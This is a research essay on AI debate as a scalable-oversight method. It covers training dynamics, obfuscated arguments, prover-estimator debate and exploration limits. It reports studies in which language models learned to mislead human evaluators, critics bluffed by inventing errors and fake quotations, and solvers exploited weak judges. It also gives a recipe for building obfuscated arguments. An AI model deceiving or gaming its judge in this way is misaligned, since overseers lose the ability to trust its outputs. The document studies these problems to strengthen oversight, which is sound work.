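Honesty recovers slowly even once the threshold is crossed. With any number of openings, the average update to the logit of opening a is π(a) · U(a), where π(a) is its probability and U(a) is its average advantage, so a rare opening gets only a small update, however good it is. In the two-opening model, with the win rates held fixed and honesty ahead, honesty takes about eight times as long to return to 50% from h = 1% as from h = 10%.

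*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a small example of how having three options can make matters worse. The learner chose among actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and initially chose the worst 94% of the time. When the best action began at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the learner came close to the optimum within 100 updates. When those two probabilities were swapped, it drifted towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. The probability of the best action fell at first, even though the updates used exact gradients.

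Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain the trap. The worst action drags down the average, which makes the second-best look good by comparison, and because the policy chooses it so often, it gets nearly the full push. Once the second-best dominates, the best action gains on it only if

π(best)/π(worst) ≥ (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards from best to worst. Put a critic with p = 0.95 into this formula. Its honest opening wins 60%, its plausible false one 50%, and a third, clumsy opening never wins. If the false opening already dominates, the honest one gains on it only when it is at least two and a half times as common as the clumsy one. The critic is past the 0.933 threshold, and yet its honest opening can go on losing ground for a while.

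As a remedy, Mei and Osband propose weighting each term of the update by the action's advantage multiplied by how improbable the action was, which in the extreme case drops every below-average action. They prove that this version escapes such traps far faster when each action has its own parameter. For a critic with p = 0.9, the remedy would help little, because the honest opening is then the below-average one.

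In a long chain of decisions, the delays can compound. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem with at most three actions in each position, give the learner exact gradients and let it start with all actions equally likely. The time to learn each key position is at least roughly the time taken for the position two places earlier, raised to the power of 1.5. Ignoring constants, if an early position took 1,000 updates, the position two places later would take at least about 32,000, the one two places after that 5.6 million, and the one two places after that 13 billion. They designed the chain as a worst case, and nobody has shown that debates resemble it. But it shows that softmax policy gradients are not guaranteed in general to reach the best strategy in a reasonable time.

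In all of these results, the learner can adjust each action separately, whereas a language model's responses share weights. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives an example in which increasing one weight favors the second-best action over the best. Once that weight exceeds 1, every update raises it further, and the learner never reaches the best action.

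### Committing too early

Removing the factor π(a) could speed up the escape by giving rare actions full-sized updates. Natural policy gradient does this, and with exact gradients it converges exponentially fast. But *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that with sampled actions, the policy has some chance of settling permanently on any action, however poor.

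This again happens because actions sampled early get reinforced and so recur. In their setting all rewards are positive, so any action the learner samples becomes more likely, even a mediocre one. For a critic, a short run of false openings at the start could be enough to make it keep choosing them.

Mei and colleagues also prove that this is a trade-off between speed and reliability. A learner that receives rewards only for the actions it samples can be guaranteed to reach the best action, but then its shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than 1/t after t updates. If it converges faster, it must sometimes settle on the wrong action. Their analysis assumes noiseless rewards and an idealised update. PPO, on which GRPO builds, is a practical relative of natural policy gradient, so the theorem suggests that GRPO may face the same trade-off but doesn't prove it.

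The baseline, a number the algorithm subtracts from each reward, can also affect which action the learner settles on. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared two baselines that made the updates equally noisy, set half a point above and half a point below a reference value. With the lower baseline, policies quickly settled on a single action, sometimes the wrong one. A mediocre reward stays positive after a low baseline is subtracted, so the learner repeats the action that earned it, whereas a high baseline makes the result negative and the learner tries other actions.

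### When other debates use up the training

In the mixed training of Qu and colleagues, ray interference held back progress on hard problems, and it could do the same to long proofs. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, trace the effect to two conditions. The tasks must compete for shared weights, and the learner must generate its own training data, so that it learns little about a task while it is bad at it. In their smallest example two tasks share one weight, and the success rate J₁ on the first changes at the rate

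2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁) · J₂(1 − J₂)

The first term is how much the critic improves on a task from that task's rewards, and the second is how much updates for the other task set it back. Let J₁ be the critic's win rate on long proofs and J₂ its win rate on short ones. If J₂ is 50%, J₁ falls whenever it is below about 15%. The second term disappears once the critic has mastered the short proofs, but by then J₁ may be very low. At a J₁ of 5%, rewards on long proofs raise it about 28 times more slowly than they would at 50%.

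The factor J(1 − J) has the same form as h(1 − h) in the choice of opening. When Schaul and colleagues trained the same model on correct answers instead of rewards, the factor became 1 − J, and the model learned fastest where it performed worst. The plateaus vanished, even though the tasks still competed. When they trained a version with eight competing tasks on rewards, each plateau took exponentially longer to get past than the one before.

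These tasks were designed to compete, whereas short and long proofs might help each other. Qu and colleagues found that adding problems the model already solved about 60% of the time did more damage than adding ones it solved about 30% of the time. In their two-problem demonstration, a closely related easy problem did much less harm than an equally easy unrelated one. Short proofs would thus be less likely to interfere with learning long ones if both came from the same area of mathematics.

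Interference like this is one thing that could slow improvement in the ten replies while the choice of opening changes quickly. The table's mild result at p = 0.9 would then no longer apply.

### What training finds first

If reinforcement learning finds simple strategies before complicated ones, it is likely to find a one-step bluff before a ten-step refutation. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) predicts this order from a mathematical idealisation of reinforcement learning and tests it on an agent looking for cheese in a grid. In about a third of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and otherwise it could be anywhere. The agent first learned to drift up and left, then to head firmly for the corner, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later to go straight to the cheese. Each stage brought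 a sudden gain in reward and a rise in a measure of the policy's complexity. The agent eventually reached the best strategy, but on a task far smaller than a debate.

Which strategy a policy learns first depends on what it already tends to do, as well as on simplicity. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a faithful way of doing a task gets an average reward of 0.8 and a hack always gets 1. When both started out equally likely, the policy learned the hack. When the hack started out rare, the policy learned the faithful method first and turned to the hack only after much more training. With small batches and large steps, runs from the same starting point ended up with different solutions. The hack gets the higher reward in this experiment, while perfect honesty does in the debate example, but what the policy learns first depends on its starting tendencies in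 both.

Experiments with language models suggest that persuasive errors often come early. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The rewards imitated human judgement. Two reward models scored the answers, and programs earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests, much as people check code in a hurry. Then 45 people assessed the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

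Approval of the answers rose by 6.0 points with one reward model and 9.4 with the other, and approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points, while correctness barely changed. Among questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, which gave more correct outputs and whose mistakes misled people far less often. The same training method could therefore produce better answers, but it produced convincing errors when the reward imitated human judgement.

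Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a sharper split when a model judged its own work. Qwen3-4B answered school-level word problems, then judged its answers without seeing the correct ones. In each round it produced four answers to each of 128 questions, and training made the answers it accepted more likely than those it rejected. Zhou used the correct answers only for checking. The model had to answer in a format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

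After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Almost all of the gain in acceptance came at the start. In five-round runs, acceptance rose to around 90% and stayed there, and accuracy still did not clearly improve. The new errors also fooled other judges. A Gemma model accepted 76% of the wrong answers produced before training and 92% of those produced after it.

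Zhou's control run used the same data and algorithm but rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, and it raised accuracy by only about 3 points. Rewarding acceptance raised the judge's pass rate by about 14 points. This indicates that errors the judge would accept were easier to learn than correct solutions. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy started at 76% to 88% and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller. That fits the threshold model, although the gap was smaller partly because a model with few wrong answers has few that the judge can wrongly accept.

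Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both player and judge, using five random seeds. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, without any clear change in accuracy, but did not rise in the other two. The same starting model could therefore learn to persuade or not, depending on randomness in training, as we would expect from the results on early commitment.

Zhou's experiments had no opposing debater to point out the errors, and Zhou notes that an adversarial second model might expose them. In the threshold model, such an opponent or a better judge lowers f, the win rate of the false argument. Zhou improved the judge by making it write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was shown. After training, a judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, while one that committed to an answer first accepted 1.2%. With f at 1.2%,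 honest replies would need to succeed only about 64% of the time for honesty to spread. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems unaided. On programming tasks, a smaller judge that usually got the answer wrong itself became slightly easier to fool under the same rule, and a judge faced with a thousand-page proof in unfamiliar mathematics is in the same position.

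## How hard true arguments are to find compared with false ones that sound right

Training favours honest arguments only if they win more often than false ones, and that depends on how much work each kind takes. An honest critic of the long proof has to notice that something is wrong, locate the false step, and explain the flaw well enough to convince the judge. A dishonest critic only has to invent an objection that sounds right and defend it.

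Noticing that a proof is flawed can take little work. A critic that finds one counterexample to the theorem knows that the proof contains a false step, even if it hasn't read the proof. How much work it takes to locate that step depends on what else the critic knows. Suppose the proof is a chain of a thousand statements, each derived from the one before. A critic that can tell whether any given statement is true can test the middle one. The flaw lies in the first half if that statement is false, and in the second half if it is true. Repeating this finds the false step in ten tests. A critic that cannot judge the intermediate statements has to check the derivations one at a time, about five hundred on average, and then still has to make its ten replies.

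Irving and colleagues expected honesty to have the advantage overall, because a liar must defend every part of a false argument, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. The advantage disappears if the opponent cannot find one.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

When Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human players and judges (*Debate update*, 2020), a dishonest player could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both players know the conclusion is false, but only a few of the many steps are wrong and neither player knows which. The honest player can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

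RSA-2048, a published number 617 digits long, illustrates the problem. Two players debate whether it has any prime factors besides itself. The honest player cites a test showing that it does and proves that the test is reliable, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest player picks some number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it, so there are none. One of those claims must be false, but the honest player can't say which. If it could reliably choose the half containing a factor each time the range was split, it would find one after about a thousand choices, and no known method can factor such numbers efficiently.

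The dishonest player can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that some step must be wrong though it can't say which. The judge then faces two long arguments, and almost any step it checks in either will be correct. Barnes and Christiano didn't believe this example would defeat debate, because the honest player might convince the judge that an error in the reliability proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they constructed obfuscated arguments for every question they studied and saw no clear way to distinguish them from honest ones.

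Their recipe requires little knowledge. The player starts with the answer it must defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest player would say, and must support the answer if the judge accepts it. The player argues for the subclaim, then repeats the procedure. After enough rounds, either the answer was true or the player has collected enough false assumptions to defend it easily, without needing to know which assumptions are false.

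Honest arguments in the same debates were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano drew two of them as trees of subclaims, and each tree had around 30 points with less than half of it filled in. To side with the honest player, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single point, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. If an argument needs 30 independent points to hold, a judge who is 99% sure of each point can be only 74% sure of the whole argument, and one who is 96% sure of each can be only 29% sure of the whole.

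Researchers concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if randomly checking parts of it would expose its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

### Betting on where the error lies

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which nobody has to locate the flaw. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover chooses a subclaim, bets that the estimator's probability is too low or too high, and splits that subclaim in turn. At the bottom, the judge rules on one small claim, and the prover earns

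bet × (verdict − estimate)

where the bet is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and the verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. Whatever the prover earns, the estimator loses. In earlier rounds, similar payments penalize the estimator if its probabilities for the subclaims don't fit the probability it gave their parent claim.

Suppose a proof has ten steps, one of them false, and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each step a probability of 0.9. The prover picks a step and bets that 0.9 is too low. Nine times out of ten the step is true and the prover gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The prover gains nothing on average, so the obfuscated argument fails even though the estimator never found the flaw. A prover whose ten steps were all true would gain 0.1 every time.

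That advantage shrinks as the proof grows. If the prover splits a thousand-step proof ten ways at each of three levels, the estimator can give each step a probability of 0.999, and an honest prover then earns only 0.001. The theory therefore requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A proof with q steps has ρ = q, because an error in any step invalidates the proof.

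Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a review of drug studies as an example of a stable argument. If two-thirds of the studies find that a drug works, overturning the majority requires discrediting a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is about 64 debates for arguments like the drug review and about 1,000 for the proof split ten ways. For the proof, this is no better than letting a critic pick branches at random.

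If stability fails, the protocol remains safe but becomes less useful. An estimator can still beat false arguments, but it can also beat true ones that depend on every detail, so a prover who knows the answer may have no winning argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to machine-checked proofs and using their protocol for looser kinds of evidence. Three of them found an error in the original theorem, and the July 2026 version repairs it with a corrected definition of stability.

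The estimator's workload is another difficulty. The proof gives an upper bound that contains the factor 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, that factor is already about a billion. A real estimator might need far less, but large numbers of subclaims still take a lot of computation, and stability saves the most when there are many of them.

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this by constructing the estimator, repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could tell them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain, so they point out that nobody could run the procedure. Training would have to find the estimator from rewards instead. That may be easier than finding the honest argument in an ordinary debate,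 since giving every step a probability of 0.999 requires no lucky guess, while guessing the false step at random succeeds once in a thousand attempts. But sensible probabilities are harder to choose when some subclaims are more suspicious than others and the prover chooses which ones to bet on.

### Knowing without being able to argue

A player may know the truth without having a short argument for it. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something they couldn't prove to a layperson, step by step, in a reasonable time. The expert relies on concepts learned from many cases, and may trust them because of experience rather than any argument from simpler principles.

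Language models also learn from examples, which is why Buhl and colleagues worry about huge argument trees. They add that some truths may be knowable only through heuristics. They think this is especially plausible in AI research, the setting of their safety case, because researchers find it hard to defend their taste and plans deductively. An honest critic might therefore be rightly confident that an experiment is badly designed, but still be unlikely to get each reply right when a judge asks why.

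A dishonest critic can choose whichever false objection is easiest to argue, while an honest critic must argue for the flaw that is actually there. Buhl and colleagues also describe how a player can make a false claim look deductively sound by defining the same term differently in different subclaims. Each subclaim is fine by itself, and a judge who sees only the last one won't notice the switch.

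Cross-examination makes it harder for a player to change the meaning of an earlier statement to suit its argument, which is why Barnes and Christiano added it to debate. The organisers save a copy of the player when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't choose the meaning that fits it best. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, though Buhl and colleagues hope that someone will combine the two.

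### How much harder would lying have to be?

In the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski tries to quantify the advantage that honest players need. In his version of debate, a player gains 1 point for a convincing rebuttal and loses 2 whenever the opponent convincingly rebuts it. Suppose one player has just lied. The other can concede, or try to expose the lie for 1 point and risk losing 2 if the liar's false reply is convincing. Trying to expose the lie is worthwhile only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as the false reply. Demski concludes that lying should be at least twice as hard as telling the truth, and preferably much harder.

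Demski notes that lies vary in difficulty, so the general argument works only if the easiest lie is twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true rebuttal. Because training tends to find the easy lies first, averaging the difficulty of all lies would make honesty look safer than it is.

Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied in the comments that Demski's assumptions already make honesty an equilibrium of ordinary debate, in which one side wins and the other loses. He accepted that AI systems might in practice fail to find the honest answer and discover that "making up BS has a better chance of winning", but he treated that as a separate matter from whether honesty is an equilibrium.

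Demski conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring. He then supposed that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a convincing rebuttal to any claim, true or false, but that rebuttals to true claims would be much harder to find. Shah had argued that if every claim has such a rebuttal, no scoring method based on the judge can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski's remaining hope was that training would find the honest rebuttals first.

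If Demski is right, limited exploration protects honesty, because a more thorough search would eventually find convincing attacks on the truth. In the long proof, limited exploration hurts honesty, because a more thorough search would find the ten right replies. Neither has to be true of every task. A judge who can check a calculation may be hard to fool about arithmetic but easy to fool about whether a result matters, so experiments have to measure, for each task, how hard true arguments are to find compared with convincing false ones.

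### Knowing the verdict and moving the judge

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) reported early evidence that language models detect flaws they don't state. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained on correct answers shows a similar gap. It learned to classify solutions well but learned to persuade the judge only slowly.

The players were Gemini 2.5 Flash-class models working on competition-style mathematics, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and the untrained solver did slightly worse.

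The critic in a normal debate always argues that the solution is wrong, but the slow critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think this is much harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. They caution that the two reward curves aren't directly comparable, so the experiment doesn't measure how large the gap is. But it shows that the model could have known more about the solutions than it managed to convey to the judge.

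The judge's instructions probably widened the gap. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. A solution with a mistake in the middle can still end in the right answer, so even a judge that accepts the critic's point may have to solve the problem itself. If the debate were about whether a proof is valid, one demonstrated error would be enough to decide it.

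Another experiment tested whether training would overcome instructions to mislead. One prompt told the solver to solve the problem in private, introduce a subtle error and present the wrong answer convincingly. At first the solver obeyed, though it sometimes wrote in its visible solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. As training continued, it began to ignore the prompt and solve the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as a solver's with the normal prompt. This happened both with and without a critic, but without one the solver later learned to exploit the judge.

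Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win. That is plausible for a solver that could already answer well over half the problems and whose deliberate errors were often crude. In terms of the long proof, it had a high chance of getting each honest move right from the start. They call the prompt a relatively mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might not stop deceiving so easily.

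The critic developed differently when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. A critic with a misleading prompt invented arithmetic errors and bluffed, the judge believed it, and training did not correct this. The prompt can't fully explain the behavior, because a critic with the normal prompt also bluffed in front of this judge, for example by making up quotations from the solution. The solver's accuracy still rose in both cases. The same training thus rewarded the solver for correct mathematics and the critic for making things up, perhaps because the solver could produce correct answers more easily than convincing wrong ones, while the critic could invent an error more easily than find one.

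Another of their experiments suggests why convincing false arguments can be easy to invent. They repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. This greatly widened the gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones for a solver rewarded for correct answers, but only slightly for a solver rewarded by the judge. Kenton and colleagues infer that learning to convince or exploit a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve problems. A trick that fools the judge on one problem may well fool it on the next, whereas each problem can need its own piece of mathematics. Training therefore has many chances to reinforce a single trick, but may have only one problem on which to reinforce a particular honest argument.

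### What more search buys each side

Without training anything, researchers can test which side gains from extra effort by sampling many arguments, scoring each with the judge and keeping the best, a method called best-of-N. Khan and colleagues used it to make debaters more persuasive in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and measured whether the judge picked the right answer to multiple-choice questions. Their debaters could read evidence that the judge could not see, so part of an honest player's advantage may have come from showing the judge the right passage.

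A 2026 study by the research group Arcadia Alignment, *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, comes closer to training. It used 28 questions from programming contests, formal proofs and visual puzzles, chosen because Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved them only some of the time. For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored the results. The researchers could then vary how hard each side searched and see whether the winning solutions were correct.

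With no critic, more search by the solver raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming questions, more search made solutions more convincing to the judge but less often correct. Adding one ordinary critique per solution largely removed this problem, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy overall. Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive because its estimates become noisier with more search and its questions may have been too easy to need better critics. A follow-up analysis posted with the study found that averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a great deal, while picking the most damaging one added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

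Selecting stronger critiques raised accuracy on five of the ten programming questions. The surest way to convince the judge was to give a small input on which the program failed. The critic was barely able to work one out, so extra attempts sometimes produced one. On one question, no critique found such an input, and selecting among them lowered accuracy. The critic had identified a plausible weakness in the program, which used a search method that assumes a curve with a single valley, but the program gave the right answer on every example the critic worked through.

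One of the successes is less reassuring in detail. The task was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a tree with N arms of length M. The solver guessed the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1) because it fitted the one example in the question. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. A weak critique checked this case, also got 6, and wrongly concluded that the formula was correct for it. The judge then gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. When a stronger critique claimed that the right answer was 4, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

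The right answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the end of an arm and one to return to the centre. From there it needs three more on average, since half the time it goes straight to the new end and half the time it takes two steps to visit the old end and return, then has to try again. The winning critique was right that the formula is wrong, but its own calculation was also wrong. In training, the judge's verdict would give that critique full reward, so a correct critique that gave the answer as 5 could hardly have scored better.

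The setup may also have put honest critics at a disadvantage. To save money, Arcadia Alignment gave Sonnet no private space to reason, so critics often claimed that a program had several faults, retracted the claims one by one, and only then found a real fault, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic that can search privately would avoid this, so the failure of harder search in this study is weaker evidence about reasoning models. Best-of-N also can't show whether a trick learned on one question would spread to others, as it could in training.

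### When the critic knows more than the judge

Extra effort by the critic helps little if the judge already knows as much as the critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared judges who heard a critic with judges who heard only the solver defend its own answer. The critic could agree or disagree. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the judge could always see the problem and the proposed answer. The table gives the change in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

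| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
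| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairings benefited. The two larger Qwen models were 9 points apart and gained a lot from a critic, while the two smaller ones were 13 points apart and gained nothing. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often once they heard a critic, without rejecting many more correct ones.

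Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings. The critic could classify answers about as well as the judge, and the judge's rate of checking the work fell by tens of percentage points once the critic spoke. The judge treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. A bluffing critic would benefit from such a judge, because a false objection fails only if someone checks it.

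Elasky and colleagues present the rule as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. The two conditions held or failed together, so the data can't show how much each one matters. The successful pairings were also the most capable. It is also uncertain whether future critics will keep an advantage over their judges. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise.

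Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals and found no measurable change, so the critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit. Their tasks suit short explanations because a judge can directly check a failing input or a wrong cell in a grid. A critic of the long proof needs ten replies to give the judge something that simple to check.

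## What the starting model must already be able to say

Training can reinforce the ten replies only if the critic sometimes gives all ten, and at first that depends entirely on the starting model. Two starting models may have learned the same mathematics, yet one may often object to a single line of a proof and defend that objection for several rounds, while the other mostly comments on the proof in general terms.

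Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C_cov = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π_ref the starting model and π* the best policy. A coefficient of 1,000 means the best policy gives some response 1,000 times as often as the starting model does.

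The best critic always gives the ten right replies. The critic with p = 0.5 gives all ten once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 debates, so its coefficient is about 1,000. Training also has to sample roughly that many debates for each honest win. If the dispute takes forty moves to settle, both numbers rise to 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹². The coefficient is a maximum over prompts, so a single long proof in the training set is enough to make it large.

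### A floor on the number of samples

Foster and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm in their framework can avoid this cost. The number of samples it needs is at least of the order of

min(C_cov, exp(R_max / β))

R_max is the largest possible difference in reward between two responses, and β is the weight of a penalty that many developers subtract from the reward to keep the policy close to the starting model. The "best policy" is the best one after subtracting this penalty. It gives each response a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(reward/β), so two wordings of the same winning argument keep their relative probabilities. Having many possible wordings therefore doesn't make an argument count as rarer.

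The exponential term lowers the minimum number of samples for a long debate only when the penalty is so strong that even the best policy hardly ever makes the honest argument. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns 0 and β is 0.1. Then exp(R_max/β) is about 22,000, far below the 10¹² samples that forty moves seemed to require. But even the best policy then plays the forty-move line only about once in 50 million debates, because a policy that played it often would lose more to the penalty than it gained in reward. For the best policy to play it half the time, β has to fall to about 0.036, which raises exp(R_max/β) to about 10¹². Qu and colleagues, like many others, train without the penalty, which leaves only the coverage coefficient.

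The proof uses a problem with one prompt and one good response, which the starting model is very unlikely to produce. An algorithm can try different weight settings until one makes that response likely, but the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of adjustable features. Or it can sample from the starting model until the response turns up, which takes about C_cov samples.

The theorem assumes that the algorithm learns about responses only by sampling them, either from the starting model or from a policy it is training. Each such policy raises or lowers the starting model's probability of a response according to a weighted sum of d features of that response, much as if one retrained only the last layer of a network. The theorem also assumes that the best policy has this form, that d is large (at least about 1/β³), and that the algorithm cannot get verdicts on a sizeable fraction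 of all possible responses. Even under these assumptions, only some problems are as hard as the theorem's worst case. Demonstrations can help because they break the sampling assumption, as when a mathematician tells the critic the honest argument.

Real networks are nonlinear, but they may behave almost linearly during reinforcement learning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared public models with linear approximations built around their starting weights. On a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, the models differed from their approximations by 0.04 to 0.13 when trained by reinforcement learning and by 12.7 to 17.9 when trained on worked examples. This supports the assumption only loosely, because the approximation adjusts all the weights, not just the last layer, and it began to fail in long runs.

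### Fewer verdicts, but not fewer attempts

Training requires the model to generate debates and the judge to decide them. In ordinary training, the judge decides every debate, so there are as many verdicts as debates. But if the judge is a human expert, a verdict costs far more than generating a debate.

Active exploration can reduce the number of verdicts needed by choosing what to try according to how informative the result would be, whereas ordinary training just samples from the current policy. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, first samples many pairs of responses from the starting model. It gets verdicts on a pair only when the two responses differ in a way unlike the differences it has already scored. With d features, there is a limited number of new kinds of difference, so the number of verdicts depends on d and the accuracy required, but not on coverage. The algorithm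 then fits a model of the reward, uses it to select promising responses from further samples, gets verdicts on those and refits.

The algorithm can still pick only responses that the starting model generates. In the forty-move dispute, the judge might have a manageable number of debates to decide, but the model would have to generate about 10¹² debates to produce one that contained the honest line. Even after training, the policy samples from the starting model and discards most of the results, so each use can again take about C_cov samples.

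An earlier method, XPO, also needs few verdicts. It adds a novelty bonus to the training objective, but nobody knows how to optimise that objective efficiently.

### One move at a time

At p = 0.5, the starting model rarely produces the whole honest line of argument, but each move in it is common. Foster and colleagues therefore define a second coefficient, the largest ratio between the best policy's probability of making a move and the starting model's, given everything said so far. For this critic, the coefficient is 2 however long the debate is.

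| Chance p of each right move | Per-move coverage | Whole-line coverage, ten moves | Whole-line coverage, forty moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 68 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 9.3 | 7,500 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 35 | 1.6 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10¹² |

They prove that the number of samples a version of their algorithm needs grows polynomially with the per-move coefficient, the length of the debate and the number of features. The algorithm keeps a collection of informative openings, returns to them, samples possible next moves and learns a policy for each move, starting with the last. Returning to an opening is easy with a language model because it can continue any text it is given.

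The method also needs a way to identify which openings are worth keeping. Kenton and colleagues' branching restarts from an opening the policy produced, and at p = 0.5 most such openings already contain a mistake. The new algorithm does better because it uses an opening's features to identify it as informative before any verdict. If the model's features distinguish a flawless sequence of replies from a flawed one, the algorithm can keep the flawless one and build on it. In the best case, the critic then needs about two samples for each move, or about 80 for forty moves. If the features don't distinguish them, the algorithm can't identify a flawless opening and loses its advantage.

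Foster and colleagues formally assume that the best policy for each move has the same simple form as before, which is stronger than assuming it for whole responses. They call the result a proof of concept, and its polynomial factors are much worse than those of the whole-response algorithm. They also leave open how to extend either method to ordinary neural networks.

### Telling the model to explore more

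Developers who want more exploration usually make the policy's choices more varied, without steering them in any particular direction. Qu and colleagues tried three ways of doing this: an entropy bonus, looser clipping of each update, and a reward for pass@k. None did better on hard problems than ordinary training, which eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them.

Coverage helps to explain why. An entropy bonus makes unlikely moves more probable, and most unlikely moves are wrong. If the bonus lowers our critic's chance of each right reply from 0.5 to 0.4, the coverage coefficient for ten replies rises from about 1,000 to about 9,500, and the honest line becomes nine times rarer. More variety would help a critic whose right moves were less likely than most of the alternatives. If it raised the chance of each right reply from 0.1 to 0.2, the honest line would become about a thousand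 times more common, but would still appear in only one debate in ten million.

Looser clipping, which allows a larger update after a rare success, also fails. Qu and colleagues argue that a single large step makes the model less confident in its usual tokens without teaching it the rare solution. Its next attempts are therefore more random, and the effect compounds. Rewards for pass@k provide no signal when every attempt fails. They also give wrong attempts some credit to encourage variety, which narrows the gap in credit between right and wrong attempts when right ones are already scarce.

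This evidence comes from one small model on mathematics, and none of the three methods searches for new kinds of argument, as active exploration does. But they are the adjustments a developer would probably try first.

### Does training go beyond the starting model?

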